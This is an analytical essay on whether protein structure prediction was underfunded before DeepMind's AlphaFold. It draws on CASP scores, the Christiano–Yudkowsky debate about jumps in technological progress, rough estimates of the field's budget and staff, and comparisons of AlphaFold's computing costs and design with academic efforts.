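# Was protein structure prediction underinvested before DeepMind's AlphaFold?

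## The AlphaFold jump and the small-field explanation

Protein structure prediction is the task of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, without an experiment. Cells build each protein as a chain of amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Collagen, for example, looks almost like a twisted rope and strengthens skin and connective tissue (Harvard Medicine, 2024). Nearly all drugs act by binding to a protein, often by fitting into a pocket in it. Biologists therefore want to know proteins' shapes, but for decades they could determine them reliably only through slow, expensive experiments. In the 1950s, John Kendrew worked out the structure of the muscle protein myoglobin using crystals grown from sperm whale meat, after failing to grow good enough ones from penguin, tortoise and porpoise. By about 2020, researchers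 had deposited roughly 150,000 distinct structures in public archives, chiefly the Protein Data Bank. Databases by then held hundreds of millions of protein sequences, which are cheap to read from DNA.

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, entered the field's regular prediction contest in 2018 and 2020 and beat every other group both times. In 2020 it won by a margin that specialists had not expected for years. One explanation is that few people and little money had gone into the problem, so a rich newcomer could leap ahead of the existing groups. This small-field explanation draws on a general view of technological progress held by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Whether it fits depends on how big the jump was and on what counts as little investment.

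### How the contest works

Researchers who test a method on structures already in the archive can easily overestimate its accuracy. To guard against this, CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run a blind test every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have found, or are about to find, but have not made public. They release only the sequences, research groups send in predicted shapes, and assessors compare these with the experimental results. The hardest category is free modelling, for proteins with no known similar structure to copy from.

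CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the experimental one and find what percentage of its amino acids sit within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the length of a typical chemical bond). The score is the average of those four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

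In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had entered his own method at CASP13, explains what the scores mean. Random predictions score about 20, models with the rough overall shape right score about 50, and those with an accurate overall shape score about 70. Scores rise above 90 only when the small details are also right, and he considers anything above 95 to be within experimental accuracy.

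### The record up to 2020

For roughly ten years before CASP10, in 2012, the best average score in free modelling hardly moved. Co-evolution analysis ended the stall. Researchers line up the sequences of many related proteins in a multiple sequence alignment and look for pairs of positions that tend to mutate together, because a change at one position often survives only if the position it touches changes to match. With enough such pairs, they can map which parts of the folded chain lie side by side. The technique helped a little at CASP11, where most of the hard targets had too few known relatives, and much more at CASP12, when several groups had begun to refine the maps with deep neural networks. A researcher who joined the field in 2017 and writes as couteiral argues in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that the breakthrough of 2020 owed much to this decade of unglamorous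 work on one idea.

Predictions were thus already improving when AlphaFold 1 appeared. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, compared its average free-modelling score with the mean gain per contest between CASP10 and CASP12, and found that it had made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one. The runner-up, from Yang Zhang's group, advanced by almost exactly one contest's worth, so the field was keeping its recent pace and DeepMind added nearly as much again. AlQuraishi told readers to treat the 1.8 figure with great caution, since the trend rests on very few contests and the difficulty of the targets varies. He also noted that the step from CASP11 to CASP12 had been about as large in absolute terms and had produced few headlines, if any. A 1.8-fold gain put DeepMind less than two years ahead of the trend, which is unusual for CASP but hardly calls for a special theory.

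AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of the other methods at CASP14. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4, and it produced the best model for 88 of 97 targets. (The median covers all categories, whereas the 2018 comparison was for free modelling only.) In earlier contests the leading groups had usually been close, and even AlphaFold 1 had come first on only about a third of targets. On some proteins AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 where the next-best method scored 20, no better than chance. AlQuraishi had worried that a high median might hide many failures, but when he saw the full distribution he found only five of 93 predictions below 70. Two of the five were for structures found by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used on floppy proteins that have no single well-defined shape. The other three were for chains that sit inside larger complexes, which AlphaFold 2 did not try to model. The organisers rated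 the targets harder than those of the previous few contests. They declared the problem solved for single protein chains, and AlQuraishi agreed, though he excluded the assembly of complexes and the process by which a chain folds.

This was far ahead of what AlQuraishi had expected. In 2018 he wrote that if the trend continued, with AlphaFold 1 included, the field might reach an average score of about 85 by 2022, two contests later. He saw no real reason to assume that it would continue, and even suspected that people had left CASP13 too optimistic, because "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". In 2020 he said he had also expected, though he had never written it down, that scores above 90 for most targets would take another ten years. When he heard that DeepMind was about to announce a solution, he guessed a median of around 80, which would already have been twice as fast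 as he had forecast. Some readers credited him with predicting the result, and he bluntly corrected them. In 2018 he had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and in 2020 the next-best group was roughly on course for that, while DeepMind had already reached 1.6.

So the rest of the field was progressing at the expected pace, and a well-placed competitor estimated that one entrant was about eight years early. That estimate relies on his memory of his own opinion, and another specialist might have said five or fifteen. There is no doubt that the entrant was years early and that nobody else was close.

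### Christiano's model

In the autumn of 2021, Christiano had a long online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about whether AI would transform the world gradually or in a sudden leap. Both used past technologies as evidence. Christiano argued that where many people are working on something and making slow, steady progress, giant jumps are rare and account for little of the total advance. He also argued that many people will generally be working on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. He meant both claims as generalisations that allow for exceptions.

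Christiano was more exact when Yudkowsky confronted him with a new system that had learned Atari games from very little play. He replied that how surprising a jump is depends on how fast progress had been before, how many people had worked on earlier projects and on the one that made the jump, and how directly those projects had aimed at the measure in question. As these factors change, a jump becomes steadily less likely, but its probability never falls to zero. This list is useful here because one can try to find out each item on it for protein structure prediction.

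Christiano used Go as his model case of a jump. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 until DeepMind took up the game (a stone is the unit of handicap, roughly the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks). Working from published ratings, he at first put DeepMind's later Go systems about five years ahead of that trend. On reflection he raised this to about ten years, and attributed at least two of them to heavier hardware during play. He attributed the jump to extremely low prior investment in computer Go, and said this is what happens when the state of the art passes from an individual programmer to a large lab.

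The small-field explanation applies this reasoning to proteins, with academic groups in place of the lone Go programmers. The two jumps look similar in size, at roughly eight and ten years, but they were measured too differently for the match to be reliable. Christiano did not apply the reasoning to proteins himself. When Yudkowsky raised AlphaFold 2, Christiano answered that he had no idea what it was good for or how large a community worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was pretty small. He said he would be surprised if research spending produced something worth far more than it had cost, though even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case that someone had picked because it went well. In later replies to readers, he restated his general view without returning to proteins. The claim that AlphaFold's field was small is therefore an application of his model that other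 people can check, not a finding he reported.

His guess about value matters because the size of the field cannot vindicate him on its own. Suppose that AlphaFold 2 was worth a great deal and that people could have known this beforehand. If many people had been working on structure prediction, then a giant jump happened in a crowded field, which counts against the first generalisation. If few had, then a valuable problem failed to attract many people, which counts against the second. A small field fully rescues Christiano's model only if the prize was also small or nobody could turn it into income.

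The timing also fits the story poorly. If a rich newcomer caused the leap, we would expect it when the newcomer arrived. DeepMind arrived in 2018 and gained less than two years on the trend. The leap came at its second attempt, when every rival knew it was there, and AlQuraishi's remark about joining only once shows that a thoughtful observer had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same reasoning. The story could still hold if DeepMind put far more into AlphaFold 2 than into AlphaFold 1, or if two years were too short for academics to respond. Christiano offered another possible explanation when he wrote that technologies now seem to appear suddenly mainly because large private projects work for a long time before they announce anything. He gave twenty person-years as an example. Outsiders saw DeepMind's scores only when CASP published them, so smooth progress inside the company would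 have looked sudden from outside. This may explain the suddenness, but it does not explain why no academic group was on a similar path.

### Yudkowsky's rival reading

Yudkowsky attributed the jump to DeepMind's abilities. He said AlphaFold 2 shocked a field that AlphaFold 1 had already shocked once, and that it combined many pieces with precedents scattered around AI research. In his view, only DeepMind knew how to build something that complicated from them without a prior example. He counted the episode as evidence against the expectation that somebody else will always have a precursor 90% as good.

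AlQuraishi's account supports the claim that the pieces were scattered. In his view, Xu's and Zhang's groups together knew enough in 2018 to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold 1. Xu had moved from predicting whether two parts of a chain touch to predicting the distance between them, and Zhang had better methods for turning such predictions into a folded structure, but neither group had combined the two advances. AlQuraishi's reconstruction of AlphaFold 2 was partly guesswork, because he had only a vague conference talk to work from, but most of the main components he listed had some precedent outside DeepMind. He and another group had each published a system that learns to predict structure from sequence end to end. Networks designed to handle three-dimensional objects had become an active subfield, and copying from known related structures was the field's oldest technique.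 The component he ranked first was a network that repeatedly returns to the raw alignment and selects which sequences to focus on each time. He thought this was new, though it had simpler precedents.

It is harder to say whether only DeepMind could have joined these pieces. Academics may have lacked the skill, or had it spread over a dozen labs with no reason to pool it. The contest result fits both explanations, so only later events could distinguish them.

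Yudkowsky also had an answer for anyone who found that the field had been thinly funded. He argued that it is normal in technology for little investment to go into the path that turns out to matter. Plenty of money went into travelling machines when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and into software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but hardly any went into the particular thing that worked. In his view, advances very often happen where investment is too thin to guarantee that two groups will overlap. He could therefore accept every figure supporting the small-field explanation and still deny that AlphaFold is an exception. The argument has some force. A field redrawn around the winning approach will always look nearly empty, so anyone testing the explanation has to define the field before counting the people in it.

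### Three senses of "underinvested"

AlQuaraishi rejected the comparison with Go in 2018, three years before Christiano emphasized that game. He wrote that Go had a handful of researchers and no direct applications, while protein folding was a central problem of biochemistry with dozens of academic groups working on it. In the same passage, he asked how such a vital problem could be so badly neglected. These statements sound contradictory, and they are compatible only because a field can have many research groups and still lack other things it needs.

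A field can be underinvested in the sense that it has too little money in total. If this was true of protein structure prediction, the field should have had few full-time researchers and small budgets, much like computer Go before DeepMind. DeepMind's spending should look large even compared with that of all academic groups combined. Academics should also be slow to catch up, because knowing how AlphaFold 2 works would not give them the means to build it. If they caught up quickly, that would be evidence against this kind of underinvestment, unless AlphaFold's success had brought new money into the field in the meantime.

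A field can instead be short of concentrated effort. Hundreds of capable people, with a respectable total budget, may work on a problem for decades without more than a few of them ever working on the same system. In that case, DeepMind's team would be large compared with any one laboratory but modest compared with the whole field, and it would stand out for having full-time engineers working together on one system. Other groups should catch up quickly once DeepMind had shown which design works, because finding that design had taken most of the effort. Rebuilding a system from a published method is a weak test of this, so RoseTTAFold, which academics built from hints before DeepMind's paper came out, is more informative than the later OpenFold.

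Spending relative to value is the sense of "underinvested" closest to Christiano's second generalisation, and it implies nothing about absolute size. A field of a thousand well-paid scientists is underinvested if the answer is worth a hundred times their salaries, and even a tiny field may be overinvested if nobody needs its problem solved. For DeepMind, the relevant figure is the return on what it spent, which by Christiano's standard would have to be well above tenfold to be surprising. Who receives the value also matters, because knowledge that helps every biologist but earns its discoverer little can stay underfunded for decades without any investor having made a mistake. Catch-up time is only indirect evidence here. People tend to enter a field when they learn that its problem is worth far more than anyone had been spending on it, so a rush of new money and teams after 2020 would suggest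 that there had been too little before.

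## How many people and how much money the field had

### Counting the researchers

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi guessed that academic researchers working on structure prediction numbered in the low hundreds. He did not explain how he reached that figure, but CASP's own numbers are close. In *CASP14 data and statistics* (2020), Kryshtafovych, one of the contest's organisers, counted about 350 predictors at roughly 100 research centres.

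Counting contest entries makes the field look about twice as large as counting research groups does. CASP12 had 188 entries, according to slides by Kryshtafovych, Monastyrskyy and Fidelis. CASP13 had 185 entries from 98 groups, according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XIII* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019). CASP14 had 215 entries from 97 groups, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

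The gap comes mostly from labs that enter more than once. Ordinary teams have three weeks to predict a structure, while servers, which are programs that work without human help, have 72 hours. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Registration Instructions* required a lab that wanted to enter both ways to register twice under different names. Some labs also ran several servers. The center's *Summary of prediction receiving status for servers at Prediction Center* includes two from David Baker's lab and three under the name Bhattacharya. According to the center's *CASP14 in numbers* (2020), only 149 of the 215 entries included predictions of whole structures. The rest covered narrower tasks, such as estimating how accurate other people's models were.

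Even the count of groups overstates how many were doing serious method development. *Training undergraduate research assistants with an outcome-oriented and skill-based mentoring strategy* describes a CASP14 team that started from scratch after attending the 2018 conference. Three undergraduates on contracts of 20 to 40 hours a week ran its predictions. The team designed new methods, but it was hardly comparable to Baker's lab. The count also leaves out some serious developers, such as the Harvard researchers behind NEMO, one of the first systems to learn structure prediction end to end, who did not enter CASP13.

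The field was not growing much either. Entries rose from 35 at the first contest to 253 at the seventh, in 2006, according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII*. None of the three contests from 2016 to 2020 reached that number. Entries are a poor measure of how many people worked in the field, but they don't suggest a rush into it before DeepMind arrived. A few hundred people had been working on structure prediction for years, far more than worked on computer Go.

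### A rough budget

Nobody seems to have added up what the world spent on structure prediction. For the contest, the grant record for the *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction* (2020) shows that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid the centre $638,701 that fiscal year to process and score predictions, not to make them. No such total exists for the Baker and Zhang labs, which were usually among the leaders, or for European funders. Adding up the leading labs' grants would not show how much they spent on prediction, because those labs also did other work, such as designing new proteins.

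Multiplying the number of researchers by the cost of each at least gives a range for the field's spending. The low and middle estimates below use CASP14's 350 predictors, and the high estimate adds 150 people to account for groups that did not enter. The shares of working time spent on structure prediction and the costs per researcher are guesses. The costs are meant to cover salary, overheads and computing.

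| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 350 | 350 | 500 |
| Share of time spent on prediction | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Full-time equivalents | 105 | 210 | 500 |
| Yearly cost of each | $100,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Yearly total | $10.5 million | $31.5 million | $100 million |

A tenfold range is wide, but it is hard to reach an estimate outside it without odd assumptions. If the field had spent the middle amount in each of the 26 years from CASP1 to CASP14, the total would be about $820 million. The true total is probably lower, since the first contests were much smaller.

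### The money spent on experiments

Governments and other funders spent far more on finding structures by experiment. The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, cite a cost on the order of $100,000 or more for each one. They put the number of unique public structures at around 130,000, so replacing them all would cost about $13 billion. (Using the higher count of 150,000 would make it $15 billion.)

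After removing near-identical deposits and Covid-19 proteins, they counted 61,638 structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank between the start of 2017 and March 2024, or about 8,500 a year. At $100,000 each, these would cost about $850 million a year, 27 times the middle estimate for prediction. Many of these deposits are new versions of familiar proteins and presumably cost less, so the true figure could be half as large, which would still be several times the high estimate for prediction.

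The $13 billion includes the cost of the Protein Structure Initiative, which the NIH ran from 2000 to 2015. The initiative funded large centres to solve many structures quickly, particularly those of proteins unlike any already known. Its centres also helped to keep CASP going. Four structural genomics centres, three of them part of the initiative, supplied most of the proteins for the 2006 contest, according to *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities*.

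AlphaFold could not have existed without these experiments, because it was trained on their results. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank to publish papers on them, so DeepMind and its academic rivals could all use the archive for free. Funders spent a lot of money on protein structures, but nearly all of it went to finding them one at a time, and very little to developing a method that might predict them all.

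### What companies did

AlQuraishi complained in 2018 that drug companies had spent "virtually no resources" on structure prediction, although some held private collections of crystal structures that rivalled the public archive for certain families of proteins. He wrote that the little work they did was almost always for a particular drug project and almost never aimed at better methods. He knew people across the industry and had seen no sign of a secret programme. This is one competitor's account, without budget figures, from a section of his essay that he introduced as a rant, but nobody has pointed to a large programme that he missed.

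Drug companies that ignored structure prediction in 2015 may have judged their own interests correctly. Hill and Stein used a database of experiments that measure how candidate drugs act on proteins to test whether AlphaFold's predictions had prompted early drug research. They looked at the three years after the predictions came out and found no shift towards proteins that had previously lacked a structure. The estimate is noisy, and the database misses most of what companies do in private. But the result is plausible, because a company has little use for a protein's shape until biologists know what the protein does in a disease, and for many of these proteins they do not.

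D. E. Shaw Research, a privately funded laboratory in New York, invested heavily in a related problem. It built special supercomputers, called Anton, to simulate the forces that move a protein's atoms as it folds. Its budget is private, and including it might raise the field's total considerably. However, the work was mainly about how proteins move and fold, and AlphaFold predicted structures by a different method.

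By 2020 other technology companies had entered the field. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, a reprint of *Nature*'s report on CASP14, says that Microsoft and Tencent both took part. *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction*, a paper by the academic MULTICOM team, ranks the server groups on the hardest targets and places Tencent's server, tFold, ahead of the team's own, alongside those of Zhang, Baker and Yang. So a very rich company with the same public data finished among the leading academics, far behind DeepMind. Nobody outside Tencent knows how much it spent, and it may have been little, but its result makes it harder to believe that the field lacked only money.

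### Where the field ends

All these counts depend on who and what is included in the field. One reader of Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky objected that this makes Christiano's model too easy to defend, because after any big jump a defender can say that few people were working on the winning approach.

Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to solar panels, rockets or semiconductors. If obscure approaches often overtook the state of the art without warning, the history of those technologies should be full of such cases, and he did not think it was. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology suddenly won at a task that people care a lot about. He also argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in big areas people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one.

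This is a reasonable answer, and it suggests defining the field as everyone working on the task, whatever their method. For AlphaFold, that means everyone working on predicting protein structures. The table shows that count between a narrower and a wider one.

| Boundary | Groups | People | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction with deep learning | about 50 | about 175 | about $16 million |
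| All structure prediction | about 100 | about 350 | $10 million to $100 million |
| All structural biology | no count | probably thousands | about $850 million for structures alone |

The first row comes from a remark by John Moult, CASP's co-founder, that about half of the CASP14 teams mentioned deep learning in their summaries. It assumes that those teams were of average size and cost, and some of them may have used deep learning only in a minor role. Even so, 50 groups is not an empty field. It would look empty only if we counted just the people building systems that learned to predict structure from sequence end to end, and nobody had a good reason to define the field that narrowly before AlphaFold 2 won.

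The history of deep learning in the field fits poorly with Christiano's reply. Researchers noticed the approach early and moved towards it, as he would expect, but the giant jump still happened. AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that Jinbo Xu's group had shown the approach's first real impact in a 2016 paper. At CASP13, deep networks raised the best precision in predicting which parts of a protein touch from 47% to 70%, and several groups did about equally well. By CASP14, half the field was using deep networks.

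His model does better at the widest boundary, but the result depends at least as much on the measure as on the boundary. Hill and Stein found that experimenters kept depositing structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold's predictions came out in July 2021, so by that measure structural biology had no jump. But the number of proteins for which a biologist can look up some kind of structure rose from about 130,000 to more than 200 million within roughly a year.

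Another comment in the same discussion was that people may flock to fields where small, steady improvements are available, in which case a field's size would be a result of smooth progress rather than its cause. Structure prediction does not fit this very well, since the contest drew its 253 entries in 2006, in the middle of a decade when scores hardly moved.

### What AlphaFold has been worth

AlphaFold's value to society has probably exceeded everything that people spent on structure prediction, but Google's direct financial return appears to have been small.

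Nobody would have paid for most of the 200 million structures AlphaFold has predicted, so it makes no sense to value them at $100,000 each, or $20 trillion in total. Experimenters have also kept working, so AlphaFold has not yet saved the cost of the experiments it might replace. One reason they continue is that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are significantly out of position, according to earlier research cited by Hill and Stein. Another is that AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while an experiment can show its shape with a drug attached.

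AlphaFold has made some experiments easier. Most crystallographers interpret their X-ray data by starting from a similar, already solved structure, a method called molecular replacement. Unfamiliar proteins often had no such structure, but a prediction can now be used instead. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who assessed the CASP14 entries, said that AlphaFold gave his lab a structure in half an hour after ten years of failed attempts. Among proteins with no known relative in the archive, the share of crystal structures solved by molecular replacement rose 21 percentage points from just under half.

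About 9% of structures solved this way, or roughly 500 a year, now start from an AlphaFold model. If each model saves $10,000 to $50,000 (a guess), the benefit is $5 million to $25 million a year. That is useful, but probably no more than the prediction field cost each year.

AlphaFold's larger effect is on what biologists study. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and compared those that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with those that did not. AlphaFold provided much more new information about the second group, so any effect on research should be larger there. Papers on those proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the first group, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. They were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, so an unrelated event is unlikely to have caused the shift.

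The comparison doesn't show how much of this was extra research and how much moved from one set of proteins to the other. Its averages imply about 41,000 papers a year, of which perhaps half concerned proteins with unsolved structures. On that basis, AlphaFold led to roughly 1,500 to 5,000 papers a year on proteins that researchers would otherwise have left alone. To cover the middle estimate of the field's yearly cost, each of those papers would have to be worth about $6,000 to $21,000 more than the work it replaced. That seems a modest requirement when a single experimental structure costs $100,000, though the benefit would have to last about as long as the spending did. This calculation also leaves out the value of any future drugs.

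None of this shows a return well above tenfold, which Christiano said would surprise him. Including the $13 billion of experiments in AlphaFold's cost would make the return look much worse, but biologists wanted the structures from those experiments anyway and had already used them.

Google gave AlphaFold's predictions away. In August 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported that AlphaFold had brought the company prestige but little direct revenue, and that the decision to make it free had caused friction inside Google. By then DeepMind had dissolved the team, and some of its members had moved to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company DeepMind launched to build on the work. A successful drug from Isomorphic could still change the financial result, but so far AlphaFold looks like a valuable discovery that was hard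 to sell, which would help explain why so few companies had tried to make it.

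## DeepMind's team, computing and organisation compared with academic groups

### People and years

AlphaFold began at a hackathon in about 2016, according to Durrani (2024), a journalist at *Chemistry World*. A few DeepMind researchers searched for "grand challenges in biology", found protein folding, and spent a week trying to train an AI agent to play Foldit, a video game from David Baker's lab in which volunteers fold proteins. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had known about the problem since university, and in 2016 he raised it with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team (Fortune, 2020). According to DeepMind's announcement of its CASP14 result, *AlphaFold* (2020), the work had taken four years, which also suggests a 2016 start.

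In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi wrote that the first team had about ten researchers. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which described AlphaFold 1, had 19 authors. The CASP14 abstract had 30, of whom 18 shared first authorship. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the full account of AlphaFold 2, had 34. These lists overstate the full-time staff, since they include Hassabis, other managers and a few outside academics. The 2021 paper credits 13 people with designing and training the network, and 13 with the data, analysis and prediction software. Only two people are in both groups, so about half the technical team did work that a university lab would usually leave to a student.

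Academic teams were much smaller than DeepMind's. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which reported third place among 98 groups at CASP13, had four authors. *Prediction of interresidue contacts with DeepMetaPSICOV in CASP13* (Kandathil, Greener and Jones, 2019), which described another entry, had three. Jones also co-authored the AlphaFold 1 paper, so DeepMind had some access to academic expertise. CASP14 had 350 predictors at 100 centres, an average of between three and four per centre. Baker's and Zhang's groups were larger, but prediction was only part of their work.

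DeepMind's team was small compared with the whole field. If ten people worked on AlphaFold for the two years before CASP13, and between 18 and 30 for the two years after it, the total was 56 to 80 person-years. The middle estimate for the field, 210 full-time equivalents, comes to 840 person-years over the same period, so DeepMind used about 7 to 10% as much labour. Its staff cost more, however. At $500,000 a year each, which is a guess, they would have cost $28 million to $40 million, against $126 million for the field. If the field's low estimate of $42 million is right, DeepMind's spending would have been close to everyone else's combined. The labour comparison is consistent with a shortage of concentrated effort, but the spending comparison doesn't rule out a shortage of funds.

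### What the computing cost

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi reported that DeepMind had trained the system on something like 128 TPUs, Google's AI chips, for several weeks, but 128 was the number of cores. DeepMind had announced that it used 16 TPUs, with 128 cores in total, over a few weeks. Each of those 16 TPUs is a board with four two-core chips, so DeepMind used 64 chips.

Jumper and colleagues also report using 128 cores, but for a shorter time, with about a week of initial training and four more days of fine-tuning. The times probably differ because the team trained the network twice, and two rounds of 11 days make roughly three weeks. The team used a first version to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of those predictions and real structures.

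Google was renting out the same chips in 2019. Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* gave a price of $32 an hour for 32 cores, and TechTarget gave the same price for 16 chips, which is $2 per chip per hour. One 11-day run would therefore have cost:

64 chips × 264 hours × $2 = $33,792

Both rounds would have cost about $68,000, less than a typical experimental structure costs. DeepMind used five versions of the final network, and even if it trained each one separately and in full, the total would have been about $200,000.

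AlphaFold 1 cost even less to train. Senior and colleagues trained each distance network for about five days on eight GPUs, the graphics processors that most researchers use for machine learning. They averaged the predictions of four networks, which together took about 3,840 GPU-hours to train. They did not name the GPU model, but TOP500 reported that Google charged $1.46 an hour for a P100. At that price, the training would have cost about $5,600, which many academic labs could have afforded.

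These figures leave out most of the project's cost, including the high cost of making predictions. Hassabis said at CASP14 that each protein had taken between 5 and 40 GPUs for hours to days. At the P100 price, 40 GPUs for two days cost about $2,800. AlQuraishi found this baffling and guessed that DeepMind might be starting each prediction from many random seeds. His guess was close, as the team ran the network repeatedly on different random samples of the alignment. The team later found that this repetition hardly improved accuracy and that dropping it made the network eight times faster.

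Failed experiments probably cost far more than the final training run. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, said in a podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), that even a very successful machine learning researcher is wrong nine times out of ten. DeepMind has not published how many training runs it made or what it spent. At rental prices, a hundred full-size runs would have cost $3.4 million, and a thousand would have cost $34 million, about as much as the staff. With the salaries guessed above, a total of $30 million to $75 million seems plausible, which is several hundred times the price of the final run.

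Comparable figures for academic entries are harder to find. AlQuraishi considered AlphaFold 2's training run large by academic standards, though unsurprising for the problem. His own lab had spent two years on networks that handle three-dimensional shapes, and the heavy computing these networks needed had slowed the lab down. At CASP13 he entered a network trained on data two years out of date because he had no time to retrain it. But he wrote that academic groups together had considerable computing power, though no single group could use all of it.

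### How the two systems work

AlphaFold 1 kept much of the field's existing recipe. Most earlier systems predicted which pairs of amino acids were in contact, usually meaning within 8 ångströms. DeepMind's network instead estimated how likely each pair was to be at each of 64 distances between 2 and 22 ångströms. The team turned these probabilities into a score for any proposed shape. Without its smaller terms, the score is:

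V = −Σ log [ P(dᵢⱼ | sequence, alignment) / P(dᵢⱼ | length) ]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between amino acids i and j in the proposed shape, and the sum covers every pair. V is low when the shape's distances match the network's predictions. Dividing by the second probability corrects for distances that are common in any protein of that length. The program then adjusts the angles of the chain step by step to lower V. Leading systems had instead tried thousands of random changes to short stretches of the chain. DeepMind did the same until partway through CASP13, when it found that the simpler method worked better.

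Most of these parts were familiar. Jumper said that the network was an off-the-shelf design from computer vision. Xu's group had also predicted distances, as had Hou and colleagues. DeepMind took a term from Baker's Rosetta software to stop atoms from overlapping. Its main new step was to turn the full range of predicted distances into a smooth score that a simple procedure could minimise.

Senior and colleagues tested which parts of the score mattered. Without the distance predictions, average accuracy fell from about 0.64 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing any of the other terms made little difference, including the correction for length, which AlQuraishi had singled out in 2018 as surprisingly important.

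AlphaFold 2 works directly with the aligned sequences, whereas its predecessors first reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of positions. It keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for information about every pair of amino acids, and updates each from the other in 48 successive blocks. Many of the updates use attention, a technique from language models in which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. Updates to the pair table work on triangles of amino acids, because the three distances between them have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

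The final part of the network turns the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves them into place. The pieces can pass through positions that would break a real chain, which makes it easier to correct one region without disturbing the rest. The result then goes back through the whole network to be refined, a step DeepMind called recycling. DeepMind trained the network end to end, using errors in the final coordinates to adjust every part of it.

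Academics had tried several of these ideas. AlQuraishi (2019) trained a single network, RGN, to predict structure from sequence in milliseconds, and the Harvard group's NEMO was also trained end to end. Another system, rawMSA, took alignments directly as input. Other ideas came from elsewhere in machine learning.

| Part of AlphaFold | Earlier work | What DeepMind did differently |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting distances | Xu's group, independently | Used the whole distribution to guide folding |
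| Reading raw alignments | rawMSA | Moved information into the pair table in every block, not just once |
| End-to-end training | RGN and NEMO | Combined it with full alignments |
| Recycling | Computer vision | Used it to refine protein structures |
| Training on its own predictions | Image recognition | Used it on protein sequences without experimental structures |

However, the precedents did not work very well. Jumper and colleagues noted that systems predicting coordinates directly had been less accurate than traditional hand-built ones. RGN did poorly at CASP13, and AlQuraishi later wondered whether he and the NEMO team had made a strategic mistake by not using full alignments. A funder looking at these systems in 2019 would have had little reason to expect a combination of them to win CASP soon.

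### One idea or many

Jumper and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed parts of AlphaFold 2, retrained it and measured how much accuracy fell, and almost every drop was small. In the 2026 interview, Jumper compared the drops with the gap between AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which he put at about 30 GDT points. Removing the attention mechanism that handles three-dimensional geometry, which many outsiders had credited for the improvement, lowered accuracy by 2 to 2.5 points. Replacing the raw alignments with the older pairwise statistics lowered it by only one or two points, although AlQuraishi had ranked the move to raw alignments as the most important change.

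The largest drop came when the team removed the geometric attention and recycling together. Jumper recalled it as perhaps 12 to 15 points, only half the gap to AlphaFold 1. He said the team had solved most problems in two ways, so either solution could compensate for the loss of the other. The sequence databases overlapped in the same way. Removing one large collection lowered the score by 0.4 points and removing another lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1.

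Ablations can therefore understate how much an idea contributed. A part that is nearly redundant in the finished system may have helped a lot when the team first added it. Even so, the ablations are strong evidence against the view that DeepMind had one brilliant insight that everyone else had missed. Jumper compared the project to a baseball team that wins with 18 doubles instead of one or two home runs. He also recalled a reviewer saying the paper contained six or seven papers' worth of ideas. At universities, those ideas might well have become six or seven papers from different labs, each reporting a gain of a point or two.

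More training data does not explain the gain either. Jumper said that both AlphaFolds used the same experimental data, and the published cut-off dates, in March and April 2018, are only weeks apart. Durrani reports that AlQuraishi later found that AlphaFold 2 was more accurate than AlphaFold 1 even when AlphaFold 2 was trained on only 1% of the Protein Data Bank. Jumper concluded that the new design improved accuracy about as much as a hundredfold increase in data would have. He called AlphaFold 2 the opposite of the "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods with more computing power end up beating systems built on human expertise. He said AlphaFold 1 used a network designed for images, whereas the team built its knowledge of evolution, geometry and physics into AlphaFold 2's network.

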